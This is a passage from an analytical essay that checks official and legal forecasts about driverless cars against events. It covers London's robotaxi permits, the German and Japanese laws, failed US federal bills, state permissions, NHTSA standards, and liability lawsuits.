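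The companies had not used the new permits. TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which must have a licensed driver in the driver's seat who is ready to intervene and legally responsible for the whole journey. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, calls the reason legal rather than technical. That seems only half right, since the permit route had been open for almost sixteen weeks and nobody had completed even its first stage. An operator has to persuade the government that its cars are safe without a driver, which is a technical test as well as a legal one.

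Wayve had indicated in May that its service would be supervised. In *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026), the UK government's 22 May announcement that applications were open, ministers said that passengers could book self-driving journeys with companies including Wayve later that year. In the same announcement, Wayve's representative looked forward to launching a "supervised passenger service". A forecaster who relied on Wayve's description rather than the government's headline would have correctly predicted what happened in September.

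People disagree about who caused the delay. Anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that TfL had refused to produce the guidance companies needed. Kersley, who interviewed TfL insiders, companies and researchers, thought this too simple and also blamed infighting at TfL, technical problems and a power struggle at City Hall. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) confirmed that TfL had promised guidance on its consent but given no date.

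TfL has reason to be slow, because it gets only one chance to object. One of its directors, Christine Calderato, told the committee that TfL could not attach conditions to a permit and would have no further role once the cars were on the street. Londoners are not pressing TfL to move faster either. In a YouGov survey in June 2026, 42% of them opposed robotaxis and 29% were in favour. National politics has also shifted since the government chose the spring date. Wright contrasts the enthusiasm of Keir Starmer's government with apparent unease about the pace among Andy Burnham's team, which replaced it.

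No driverless permit had followed by the autumn. Wright found that by mid-October none of the three prospective operators had formally applied to the DVSA. The three were Wayve with Uber, Waymo, and Lyft's taxi app Freenow with Baidu. On 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026), Uber and Wayve's rides still carried licensed drivers, and TfL had cleared the modifications for no more than 15 cars. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, was lobbying for more control and had raised the possibility of a cap on the number of robotaxis. Asked in September how long approval for rides without a safety driver would take, Uber's head of autonomous mobility said that the process was "still playing out", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

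With so many steps left, a public driverless service in London before the end of 2026 is close to impossible. Ministers will then also miss the date they gave in May 2024, unless supervised cars count as "self-driving vehicles on the roads". By that definition, their forecast was already true when they made it, because companies had been running trials of supervised cars in Britain since January 2015.

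The spring 2026 forecast is harder to score. Alexander's department said that firms "will be able to" run pilots without a safety driver, and from 15 May they could apply to do so. It also said that pilots were "set to start", but by December they were about six months late. Officials controlled when firms could apply, apart from a vote in Parliament that they could expect to win. Starting the pilots also required a company with a car that was ready and the consent of a city that had doubts.

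### Germany's law without a service

Germany had a law for level 4 cars almost five years before Britain's permits became available. Its Act on Autonomous Driving came into force on 28 July 2021 and covers regular services as well as tests. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and the authorities in each state approve the area where it will run. Nobody has to be in the driver's seat, but a "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off or authorise a manoeuvre remotely. The government also had to write secondary legislation, which it finished in the summer of 2022. It had aimed to have autonomous vehicles in regular operation by that year.

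Germany met the aim only in one garage at Stuttgart airport, where in November 2022 the federal authority approved a system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz that parks cars with nobody inside them. Passenger services progressed much more slowly. Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA and the national railway, Deutsche Bahn, both went on testing with safety drivers, and the London committee wrote in October 2026 that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched anywhere in Europe. In late August 2026 Waymo announced that it would start mapping streets in Germany within weeks and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

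Germany's experience weakens the argument that the law caused Britain's delay. Waymo could have applied in Germany at any time after 2021 but expanded in American cities instead. Until recently, very few companies could run a driverless service, and they had plenty of work at home. The German rules may also have been part of the problem, since getting two sets of approvals from different authorities may have looked expensive for one European city. The lack of robotaxis in Germany is consistent with both explanations. Either way, the date of the German law was a poor predictor of when robotaxis would arrive there.

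### Japan's carts and its missing taxis

In October 2015, before Hammond's forecast, Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, said that people would be able to get around Tokyo in self-driving cars in 2020, when the city was due to host the Olympics. When the Games took place a year late, Toyota ran self-driving shuttles in the athletes' village with staff on board. It suspended them for several days after one hit a visually impaired Paralympic athlete.

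Japan's parliament amended the road traffic law in April 2022, and the change took effect on 1 April 2023. An operator now needs permission from the prefectural (regional) public safety commission and must appoint someone to oversee the vehicles, who can do so remotely.

The first service under the new rules opened in the small town of Eiheiji on 21 May 2023, seven weeks after they took effect. This was the shortest gap between a law and its use in the three countries. The operator had already been running electric carts at roughly 12 kilometres an hour along about two kilometres of a former railway line closed to ordinary traffic, with one person watching several carts remotely. Because the technology, route and staff were in place, legal permission was the last obstacle, and the date the rules took effect predicted the opening well. However, a cart hit a parked bicycle that October, and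 the service stopped until the following spring.

Places without a project like Eiheiji's already running took much longer. Japan's government wanted driverless services in about 50 places by fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026, and in more than 100 by fiscal 2027. In 2025 only around ten had permission for level 4, mostly for slow buses on fixed routes.

Honda announced in October 2023 that it would open a robotaxi service in Tokyo in early 2026 with cars from Cruise. The law already allowed such a service, but Honda dropped the plan after GM stopped funding Cruise. Someone who had correctly predicted every date in the Japanese legislation would still have been wrong about Honda's taxis, because the service depended on GM's funding. Waymo began collecting data in Tokyo in the spring of 2025, with drivers from a local taxi company at the wheel.

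## Federal bills and state rules in the United States

Britain, Germany and Japan changed their national laws before driverless taxis arrived, but in the United States the taxis began operating without a new national law. As of 5 December 2026, Congress has enacted no statute on the safety of driverless cars, although the House passed a bill in 2017 and members have introduced new versions several times since. Companies run their services under state laws, but the cars must meet federal vehicle standards, many of which date from long before anyone expected driverless cars.

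### Foxx's forecasts

Anthony Foxx, President Barack Obama's transportation secretary, made the best-known official forecasts for driverless cars. He said at the Frankfurt motor show in September 2015 that he expected them to be in use all over the world within ten years. In a 2016 interview he said autonomous vehicles would be operating across the United States by 2021, and described families leaving home and calling a car to take them to work or school.

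At the end of 2021, the American public could order driverless taxis only from Waymo in the Phoenix suburbs. If a dozen cities count as "across the country", the forecast came true in 2026, more than four years late. The worldwide forecast also failed, since no European city had a driverless passenger service in September 2025.

Foxx was more accurate about what his own department would do. In January 2016 he promised federal guidance on automated cars within six months, and the department published it on 20 September, about two months late. The guidance was voluntary, so he could issue it without a vote in Congress and before self-driving cars were finished. He also asked Congress for nearly $4 billion over ten years for pilot projects but did not get it.

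### What the 2017 bills would have done

The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote on 6 September 2017, after a committee approved it 54 to 0. On 4 October the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version, the AV START Act, written by John Thune, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat.

Both bills dealt with a long-standing division between federal and state regulation. The federal government regulates the vehicle, through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while the states regulate the driver, through licences, insurance and traffic law. Driving software falls under both, because a rule about how a car must react to a fire engine could be a traffic law or a design requirement. The bills would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated cars. Lawyers call this preemption, a federal law's power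 to override state laws on the same matter. In return, manufacturers would have had to give NHTSA safety reports on their systems and write cybersecurity plans.

The bills would also have let companies sell many more cars that did not meet federal standards. NHTSA can exempt a manufacturer from a standard if its vehicle is as safe in some other way, which is how a company can legally sell a car without a steering wheel. The exemption covers 2,500 vehicles a year and lasts two years, and the company can apply to renew it.

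| Year of exemption | Existing limit per manufacturer | House bill | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,500 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Second | 2,500 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Third | 2,500, if renewed | 100,000 | 80,000 |

The House bill would have let one manufacturer sell 175,000 exempt cars over three years, compared with 7,500 under existing law, which allows 2,500 a year. Legislators argued hard over these numbers, but the main obstacle turned out to be getting a decision from NHTSA, and a higher limit would have helped only companies that could get one. GM applied in January 2018 for permission to run cars without steering wheels. NHTSA took 14 months to ask for public comments, and GM withdrew the application in 2020. Nuro, a delivery company, obtained the first exemption for a self-driving vehicle in February 2020, more than a year after applying, and never came near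 its limit.

### How AV START failed

Opposition grew after the committee vote. Five Democratic senators published a letter against the bill in March 2018, the month of the Tempe crash, and consumer, cycling and pedestrian groups also opposed it. One objection was that the bill would block state rules before federal ones were in place. Under the committee's text, states could not regulate the subjects that manufacturers covered in their safety reports, and NHTSA might have taken years to write standards on those subjects. Until then, the public would have had to rely on those reports and NHTSA's general power to order recalls.

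Trial lawyers, who represent injured people in court, also feared that preemption would block lawsuits under state law. They objected to forced arbitration, in which a company's terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. People who order a taxi through an app have usually agreed to such terms without reading them.

These objections were enough to stop the bill. Eno Center for Transportation's *New AV START Discussion Draft Addresses Some Stakeholder Concerns* (2018) explains that the majority leader would not give floor time to bills outside a short list of essential ones unless every senator agreed to limit debate. A few opponents could therefore keep the bill off the floor even if most senators supported it.

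Thune and Peters tried to win over the opponents with a new draft on 3 December 2018. It would make arbitration clauses unenforceable for deaths and injuries in driverless-car incidents, unless the vehicle complied with federal safety standards. This exception gave manufacturers a reason to want those standards written. The draft also stated that traffic laws did not count as rules about "design, construction, or performance", so states could keep enforcing them. Exemptions would last at most five years, and NHTSA would review each one annually.

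That Monday the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' group, said it could support the language on arbitration and state-law claims. By Friday it opposed the bill. It told lawmakers that it had now read the whole draft and that several new sections would harm the rights of consumers, passengers and other road users. Courtney's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support* shows that this was less of a reversal than it sounded, because Monday's endorsement had been lukewarm and left open the possibility of problems elsewhere in the bill. But Thune had called the lawyers a "big part of the equation" for winning over Democrats.

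The remaining plan was to attach the bill to the year-end spending legislation, which Congress had to pass to keep the government open. This would have bypassed the three senators who were still publicly unhappy with the bill, but it needed the support of the Speaker and the majority leader, 218 votes in the House, 60 in the Senate and the president's signature. Jan Schakowsky, the House bill's lead Democratic sponsor, came out against the plan, saying the Senate had not consulted the House and the draft fell "woefully short" on safety and privacy.

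On 19 December Thune said of AV START, "You can put a nail in that coffin." Dodge (2018), in *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now*, attributed the bill's failure to Democrats' objections over privacy, safety and preemption. The Senate passed a stopgap spending bill without AV START. The spending bill then stalled in a dispute over President Trump's border wall, so AV START would have stalled too if it had been attached.

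Within days, Thune said the bill "could even possibly move" with a funding bill early in the next Congress, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *With AV START Dead for 2018, Supporters Look to Next Congress* (2018), but it did not. The words "could" and "possibly" make his statement hard to call a forecast, but companies and the law firms that had told clients to expect a federal law had little else to go on.

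### Later bills and the highway deadline

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, introduced similar bills in 2020 and 2021, but neither became law. In January 2026 they released a draft of a new SELF DRIVE Act, which would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of self-driving vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

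The new version relies on a "safety case", a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. Manufacturers would certify their own safety cases, and states could not regulate a vehicle's design once its maker had one on file. Critics told a House hearing that the bill did not require manufacturers to submit the documents routinely. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted more data on stoppages, citing a power cut in San Francisco that had left Waymo cars blocking traffic. Unions also opposed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

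A House subcommittee approved the bill on 10 February by 12 votes to 11, a much narrower margin than the earlier 54 to 0. Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, but said she truly believed that a bipartisan framework would become law. Smart Cities Dive (2026) also quotes Brett Guthrie, who chairs the full committee, as saying of the 30 September deadline for Congress to renew its transport programmes, "it's a time limit we're trying to meet."

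This repeated the 2018 plan, but with a highway bill instead of a spending bill. On 22 May the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion package. It included a federal framework for driverless trucks but not for cars, which fall under Guthrie's committee. The bill would have given the Transportation Department two years to write a safety standard and required a human on board any truck carrying hazardous materials that require warning signs. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, expected that the full House might take up the bill in June or July. The headline was premature because only a committee had passed the bill.

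In July the committee's chair, Sam Graves, postponed the floor vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). In September Congress extended the existing programmes to 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). Democrats then won the House in the November elections. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, counted fewer than 20 working days left and noted that the full House had never debated the bill. On 2 December, *Division J Coalition Urges Congress to Restore Guaranteed Transportation Funding* (Wood, 2026) still described the multiyear transport bill as "upcoming".

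The phrase "must-pass" misled people in both 2018 and 2026. Congress has to continue the funding, but it can do that with a short extension that carries none of the riders. So Guthrie's September deadline was real for the road programmes, but it did very little to force a decision on driverless cars.

By early January, all five Congresses since 2017 will have failed to pass a driverless-car law. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, adds one success and one failure to the record and gives the next Congress a chance of (0 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or about 14%. The true chance is probably higher, because millions of people now use the cars, members of both parties say they want a law, and Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the transport committee, wants to start from the 2026 bill. But that bill's truck provisions are closer to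 passing than anything on taxis, and the dispute over preemption is nine years old. Some members have turned to smaller bills. Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced one in July to keep driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

### Driverless services under state law

Nevada enacted the first state law on self-driving cars in June 2011, and in May 2012 Google received the first test licence under it. Early state laws mostly covered tests with a human on board. The table below starts from when a state clearly allowed cars to run with nobody inside.

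| State | Permission to run with no human on board | First driverless taxi service for the public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | March 2018, governor's order | October 2020, Waymo | 2 years 7 months |
| California | April 2018, agency rules | February 2022, Cruise | 3 years 10 months |
| Texas | September 2017, statute | December 2022, Cruise | 5 years 3 months |
| Georgia | July 2017, statute | June 2025, Waymo | 7 years 11 months |
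| Nevada | June 2017, statute | September 2025, Zoox | 8 years 3 months |

The five permissions came within ten months of one another, but the services opened over almost five years, with Nevada, the pioneer, last. Companies went first to places that suited their cars and staff, so the date of a state's law was a poor guide to when service would begin there, just as it had been in Germany.

Arizona shows that a company could run driverless cars with little law in place. Governor Doug Ducey told state agencies in 2015 to support testing. State law did not require a human at the wheel, and Waymo began running cars without one near Phoenix in October 2017. Ducey's order of March 2018 set basic conditions, such as the ability to stop safely after a failure. The legislature did not pass rules until 2021, after Waymo had opened its service to the public.

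California took the opposite approach and missed its own deadline. A 2012 law required the Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules by 1 January 2015. The department finished its rules for testing with a human driver on time, and they took effect in September 2014. The rules for public use were harder to write, because officials had to decide how safe a driverless car should be when no company could show them one in regular service. A first draft, in December 2015, would have required a licensed driver in every car. The final rules dropped that requirement and took effect on 2 April 2018, three years and three months late.

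The delay probably did Californians little harm. No company was ready to carry the public without a driver in 2015, and none did so in San Francisco until nearly four years after the rules took effect. The delay may have helped Arizona, though, since Waymo needed somewhere to test in 2017.

States can also narrow the permissions they have granted. California's freeway ban of November 2026 changed Waymo's service in other states too, without any federal law. Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage, and *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness, pushback and litigation as they move from testing to deployment.

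Trial lawyers helped stop AV START, but Waymo reached 15 cities without it, and all five gaps in the table opened after legal permission was in place. These facts weigh against the claim in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026) that the injury-lawsuit industry is the biggest obstacle to the spread of safer cars.

### Cars without pedals

Federal rules have mattered most to companies that want to leave out the steering wheel and pedals. Waymo's taxis still have both, so they can meet the ordinary standards. Zoox designed its vehicle without either and could not charge for rides in Las Vegas until it had federal approval. It petitioned NHTSA and obtained approval in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

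American manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA checks afterwards. Tesla put its first Cybercabs into service in Austin on 3 September 2026 without asking the agency for approval first. It told NHTSA that the cars met every applicable standard, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles. Investigators want to know how far Tesla's certification relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to a car without manual controls.

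The federal standard for brakes requires a foot control, and Tesla's Cybercab has none. On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which it had to answer under oath. They cover the brakes, the mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns, and whether Tesla used temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla asked for eight more weeks beyond the 30 September deadline and got until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla's public reply was a single sentence marking the entire file as confidential. If NHTSA accepts that a standard written for pedals does not apply to a car without them, companies will have much less need for exemptions or a new law.

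NHTSA is also changing the standards. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. In July its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would "absolutely" consider ending the steering-wheel requirement, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the agency began eight such rulemakings in a year, covering items including wipers, lighting and mirrors. The old standards remain in force until the agency finishes these rulemakings.

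NHTSA took two years, from March 2020 to March 2022, to adapt its crash-protection standards to cars without steering wheels, and about ten months to turn its 2023 proposal on automatic braking into a final rule. At those speeds, the brake-pedal change would become final between spring 2027 and summer 2028.

Other federal duties have needed no new statute. Since June 2021 NHTSA has used its existing powers to require companies to report crashes involving automated cars, and in 2026 it began work on requirements for how such cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A 2018 forecast that Congress would regulate driverless cars by 2022 would have been wrong, but a forecast that federal regulators would impose a duty on driverless-car companies by then would have been right.

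### A braking rule that waited for the technology

Automatic emergency braking stops a car when the driver fails to react to an obstacle. In 2021 Congress ordered the Transportation Department to require it in new passenger vehicles. NHTSA issued the final rule in spring 2024, giving large manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026 it proposed extending that deadline to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032.

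Morrison's reason was that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". The rule requires systems to activate at up to 90 miles per hour and to avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA also invited comments on how often the systems brake for no reason, which can itself cause crashes.

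Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group argues that carmakers already had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The group also finds it odd that the Department of Transportation is hurrying driverless cars onto the road while giving carmakers more time on the braking that such cars depend on.

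The 90% figure does not settle the argument, because "some form" of braking can be much weaker than the rule demands. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to make a basic version standard by September 2022, and largely kept their promise. They knew they could already build that version, whereas in 2024 NHTSA was setting a deadline for performance it expected them to reach later. Critics can reasonably answer that a deadline is supposed to push manufacturers, and that moving it whenever they fall behind gives them less reason to hurry.

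If NHTSA adopts the change, the date will have moved two years in about 2.6 years, a slip rate of just under 0.8 years per year, but one revision is too few to project from. The legal date remains 2029 until the agency issues another final rule, which must follow a 60-day public comment period that starts when the proposal is officially published. NHTSA can make the change without Congress because the 2021 law left the application date to the department.

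## What lawyers expected of liability and reform

Many law firms published forecasts about self-driving cars. Some predicted when Congress would pass a law, and others named the legal problem most likely to hold the cars back. A common choice was liability, the question of who pays when a car causes harm.

### When the law would come

Foley & Lardner, an American law firm with a large automotive practice, told clients in its outlook for "2018 and beyond" to prepare for "the expected passage of the first federal legislation to regulate autonomous vehicles". At about the same time, the firm wrote in the National Law Review that lawmakers in Washington were "close to setting the course". The forecast was reasonable, since both 2017 bills had passed their early votes easily. But neither became law, and if clients took the outlook to mean 2018, the legislation is now almost eight years late.

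In early 2019 Foley & Lardner attributed the Senate bill's failure mainly to safety concerns. Opponents thought the bill would rush cars onto the market without making them meet every existing standard, and the Tempe crash had happened less than a year before. Faegre Drinker's *Congress Fails to Enact First-Ever Significant Federal Legislation on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) put more weight on the budget fight over the border wall and on Democrats' objections. Foley had earlier called it inefficient for 50 states to dictate the industry's development, but now suggested that taking more time over a safety bill might be best. The firm's lawyers knew what the bills would do, but legal expertise was little help in predicting whether the Senate would vote on them.

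Faegre made a better forecast in the same note. It said a new bill could take "months or, more likely, years", and expected federal regulators to leave most matters to the states until the end of President Trump's first term, which they did. It was less accurate in thinking that NHTSA needed Congress to update the 1966 vehicle safety act, because the agency has since ordered crash reports and started rewriting its standards without an update.

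Regulators were more optimistic. Two-thirds of those in a survey that the law firm Perkins Coie published in January 2019 expected federal rules within five years, according to Smart Cities Dive. By January 2024 NHTSA had acted under its existing powers, but Congress had not passed a statute. Whether the regulators were right depends on whether "federal rules" includes the agency's measures or only rules on how a driverless car must drive.

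British lawyers came closer when they forecast their own work. The Law Commissions planned a three-year review and finished about ten months late. British law firms also ran surveys, but some asked questions that could not be checked against later events. Kennedys (2017) polled 1,000 British adults on how comfortable they felt with driverless vehicles.

### What the law firms' surveys measured

In October 2017 Foley & Lardner published a survey of 83 executives, most of them directors or above, from carmakers, suppliers, start-ups, investment firms and technology companies. According to *Foley Survey Reveals Bullish but Measured Outlook in Race to Self-Driving Cars*, 35% chose safety as the main obstacle to autonomous vehicles and 24% chose consumers' readiness to adopt them.

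In a separate question about legal risks, 63% of respondents were worried about cyberattacks, 58% about protecting intellectual property and 55% about liability for injuries and property damage, according to the National Law Review. With 83 respondents, the gap between cyberattacks and liability was only about six people. One respondent, from a start-up, did forecast that regulation and arguments over liability would make the transition "much slower than most analysts anticipate".

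Respondents to the Perkins Coie (2019) survey ranked liability higher. The firm ran the survey with the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, a trade body for makers of drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and more than 260 industry leaders and state and federal regulators replied. Half of them considered liability the top obstacle to bringing the cars to market, slightly more than chose consumers' perceptions of safety, according to Billboard Insider's *An Update on Autonomous Vehicles*. But when asked about growth over the next five years, respondents put consumers' perceptions first, so a reader could cite the survey for either answer. The second result is in the headline of Perkins Coie's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology Races Ahead, But Industry Leaders Seek Consistent Rules*.

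A law firm's survey can show what its clients and contacts were worried about at the time, but it is weaker evidence of what will happen, because the people who reply are not a random sample of the industry and the firm sells advice on the risks it asks about. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, which campaigns against litigation, had an even clearer interest in the results of its *Torts of the Future Survey 2017* (2017). The poll of 1,502 American consumers found that 77% thought lawsuits would impede innovation in technologies such as driverless cars, though few of them can have had any way of knowing.

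Safety has held up best among the answers in the two law firms' surveys. Companies spent the years after 2017 trying to make the cars good enough to run without a human. Consumers' reluctance mattered less than the executives feared, at least in the cities where Waymo opened.

### Smith's case that the cars were already legal

In 2012 many journalists assumed that driverless cars were illegal. Bryant Walker Smith, then a fellow at Stanford Law School, studied the question and found no law that categorically prohibited automated driving, a result he summarised in *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* (Smith, 2013).

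Smith started from the principle that everything is permitted unless a law prohibits it. He then looked for a prohibition in the vehicle codes of all 50 states, in NHTSA's regulations and in the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic. The treaty was one of the stronger challenges because it requires every vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times, and no state can override it. Smith argued that a car that drives as safely and lawfully as a human is under control, whether its legal driver is a person, a computer or a company.

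If he was right, Nevada, Florida and California had begun to regulate cars that were already legal, although newspapers reported that the states had legalised them. Nevada required special registration for both the car and its operator. Neighbouring Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, required neither.

Smith thought the law was unclear. New York required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, and Legally Sociable's *A summary* (2013) quotes his warning that, for self-driving cars, existing law might "discourage their introduction or complicate their operation". He says in Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who’s at the Wheel?* that a state that supports the cars may well decide its laws already allow them, while one that resists them will probably decide the opposite.

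Smith was right about Arizona, where Waymo ran driverless cars before the state had set any conditions for them. New York, by contrast, required a licensed person in every test car and direct supervision by the state police. Smith's warning about discouragement also held up. According to Faegre, Audi left its level 3 system out of the cars it sold in the United States partly because it was unclear how federal and state laws applied to the system.

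Smith gave no date, but a company that accepted his argument in 2012 would have looked for a welcoming state instead of waiting for Congress. His argument was better guidance than Foley's outlook five years later.

### Marchant and Lindor's warning about liability

Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, argued that a car could make the roads safer and still ruin its maker through liability. They cited a federal study of 5,471 crashes, which found that the driver was the primary cause of 5,096 and the vehicle was the primary cause of 130, or about 2.4%. At that rate, carmakers might answer for 24 of every 1,000 ordinary crashes. If self-driving cars prevented 90% of those crashes and their makers had to answer for half of the remaining 100, the makers would face 50 claims, about twice as many as before.

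They also expected makers to lose most of those claims. To prove a design defective, an injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. After a crash, an expert can almost always think of a small software change that would have prevented it. The jury then compares the low cost of that change with a death, rather than comparing the car with the human driver it replaced, so the car's better overall record is little defence.

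Juries might also be harsh, because people react strongly when a safety device causes harm. Marchant and Lindor cite a Georgia jury that awarded $101 million in punitive damages over the position of the fuel tank in a GM pickup truck, even though GM had argued that the truck was safer overall than most vehicles. An appeals court overturned the award in 1994, so the case is better evidence of jurors' anger than of what carmakers end up paying.

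They concluded that liability "may be a barrier" if the cars failed often, and suggested that legislators could limit it, as Congress had for nuclear power in 1957 and childhood vaccines in 1986. Two law professors expected a larger change. In Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, they predicted that automated vehicles would dominate the roads "in the coming years" and would need a new legal regime. They compared the moment to the creation of workers' compensation, which pays injured employees without a lawsuit over fault.

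American driverless services started without any such regime. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, counted 29 states with self-driving laws and found that most of these laws did not change liability standards. Under Colorado's 2017 act, existing law decides who is liable when a car is driving itself. Marchant and Bazzi still called manufacturers' fear of liability one of the greatest roadblocks to deployment, and thought it had "no doubt" contributed to the delays that companies announced in 2019. But the companies had blamed uncertainty about how safe the cars needed to be and how to prove it. Six months after the article appeared, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs.

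Liability costs were also small beside the cost of development. Cruise reportedly paid $8 million to $12 million to the pedestrian its car dragged in San Francisco, around a thousandth of what GM spent on the company. Marchant and Lindor were thinking mainly of manufacturers that sell cars to the public. A taxi company, by contrast, collects every fare and would have to insure its cars and drivers anyway, so much of the extra liability replaces a cost it already had. Marchant and Lindor's argument may still apply to private cars. Nobody can count the models that carmakers decided not to sell, but Audi's decision suggests there were some.

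### What the courts did with existing law

The main cases turned on ordinary rules about negligence, defective products and misleading claims. The table lists them in order of outcome.

| Crash | Who was driving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | Test car, employee on board | Settled within 11 days |
| GM's Cruise, San Francisco, December 2017 | Test car, human on board | Settled by June 2018 |
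| Tesla, Los Angeles, 2019 | Customer using Autopilot | Jury cleared Tesla, April 2023 |
| Tesla, near Los Angeles, 2019 | Customer using Autopilot | Jury cleared Tesla, October 2023 |
| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | Driverless | Settled, reportedly in 2024 |
| Tesla, Key Largo, Florida, April 2019 | Customer using Autopilot | $243 million verdict, August 2025; appeal pending |
| Tesla, Arizona, 2023 | Customer using Full Self-Driving | Settled, mid-2026 |
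| Tesla, Contra Costa County, California, February 2023 | Customer using Autopilot | Settled, September 2026 |

The second case fits Marchant and Bazzi's prediction that people would sue the maker even when its car had not caused the crash. A motorcyclist hit a Cruise car that had started to change lanes and then moved back. The police report blamed him alone, but he sued and GM settled. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken the case if it had involved an ordinary car.

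George McGee was reaching for a dropped phone in Key Largo when his Tesla went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible, and it owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict was the first by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot crash, and the judge refused to overturn it in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, and dozens of similar cases are in the courts (Electrek, 2026).

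The Florida verdict shows how broadly courts can apply existing law. Marchant and Lindor describe a 1949 ruling on a collision involving a plane on autopilot, in which the judge blamed the pilot because those in charge had to keep a lookout. The Florida jurors accepted that McGee should have been watching the road, but they also held the maker partly responsible.

Tesla has since settled other cases, including one over the death of Johna Story, the first known pedestrian death linked to its automation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, describes a pattern of Tesla settling fatal cases just before trial and says it lost badly the one time it did not. That leaves out the October 2023 verdict, which Tesla won in another fatal case.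 Because Tesla chooses which cases to settle, the few verdicts are a poor guide to what juries would decide in the rest.

Missed forecasts have become evidence in these disputes. In the Contra Costa case, the judge ruled in May 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and that the family could sue over Musk's public statements about the system. Marchant and Bazzi had listed exaggerated safety claims among the factors likely to turn jurors against a company. Tesla has also asked an appeals court to stop buyers who say it deceived them about "self-driving" cars from suing as a group, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

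All five Tesla cases involved a human who was supposed to be watching the road, so they provide little evidence about the situation that most worried Marchant and Lindor, in which a jury has no driver to blame. The 2024 Cruise settlement left open how a jury would decide such a case.

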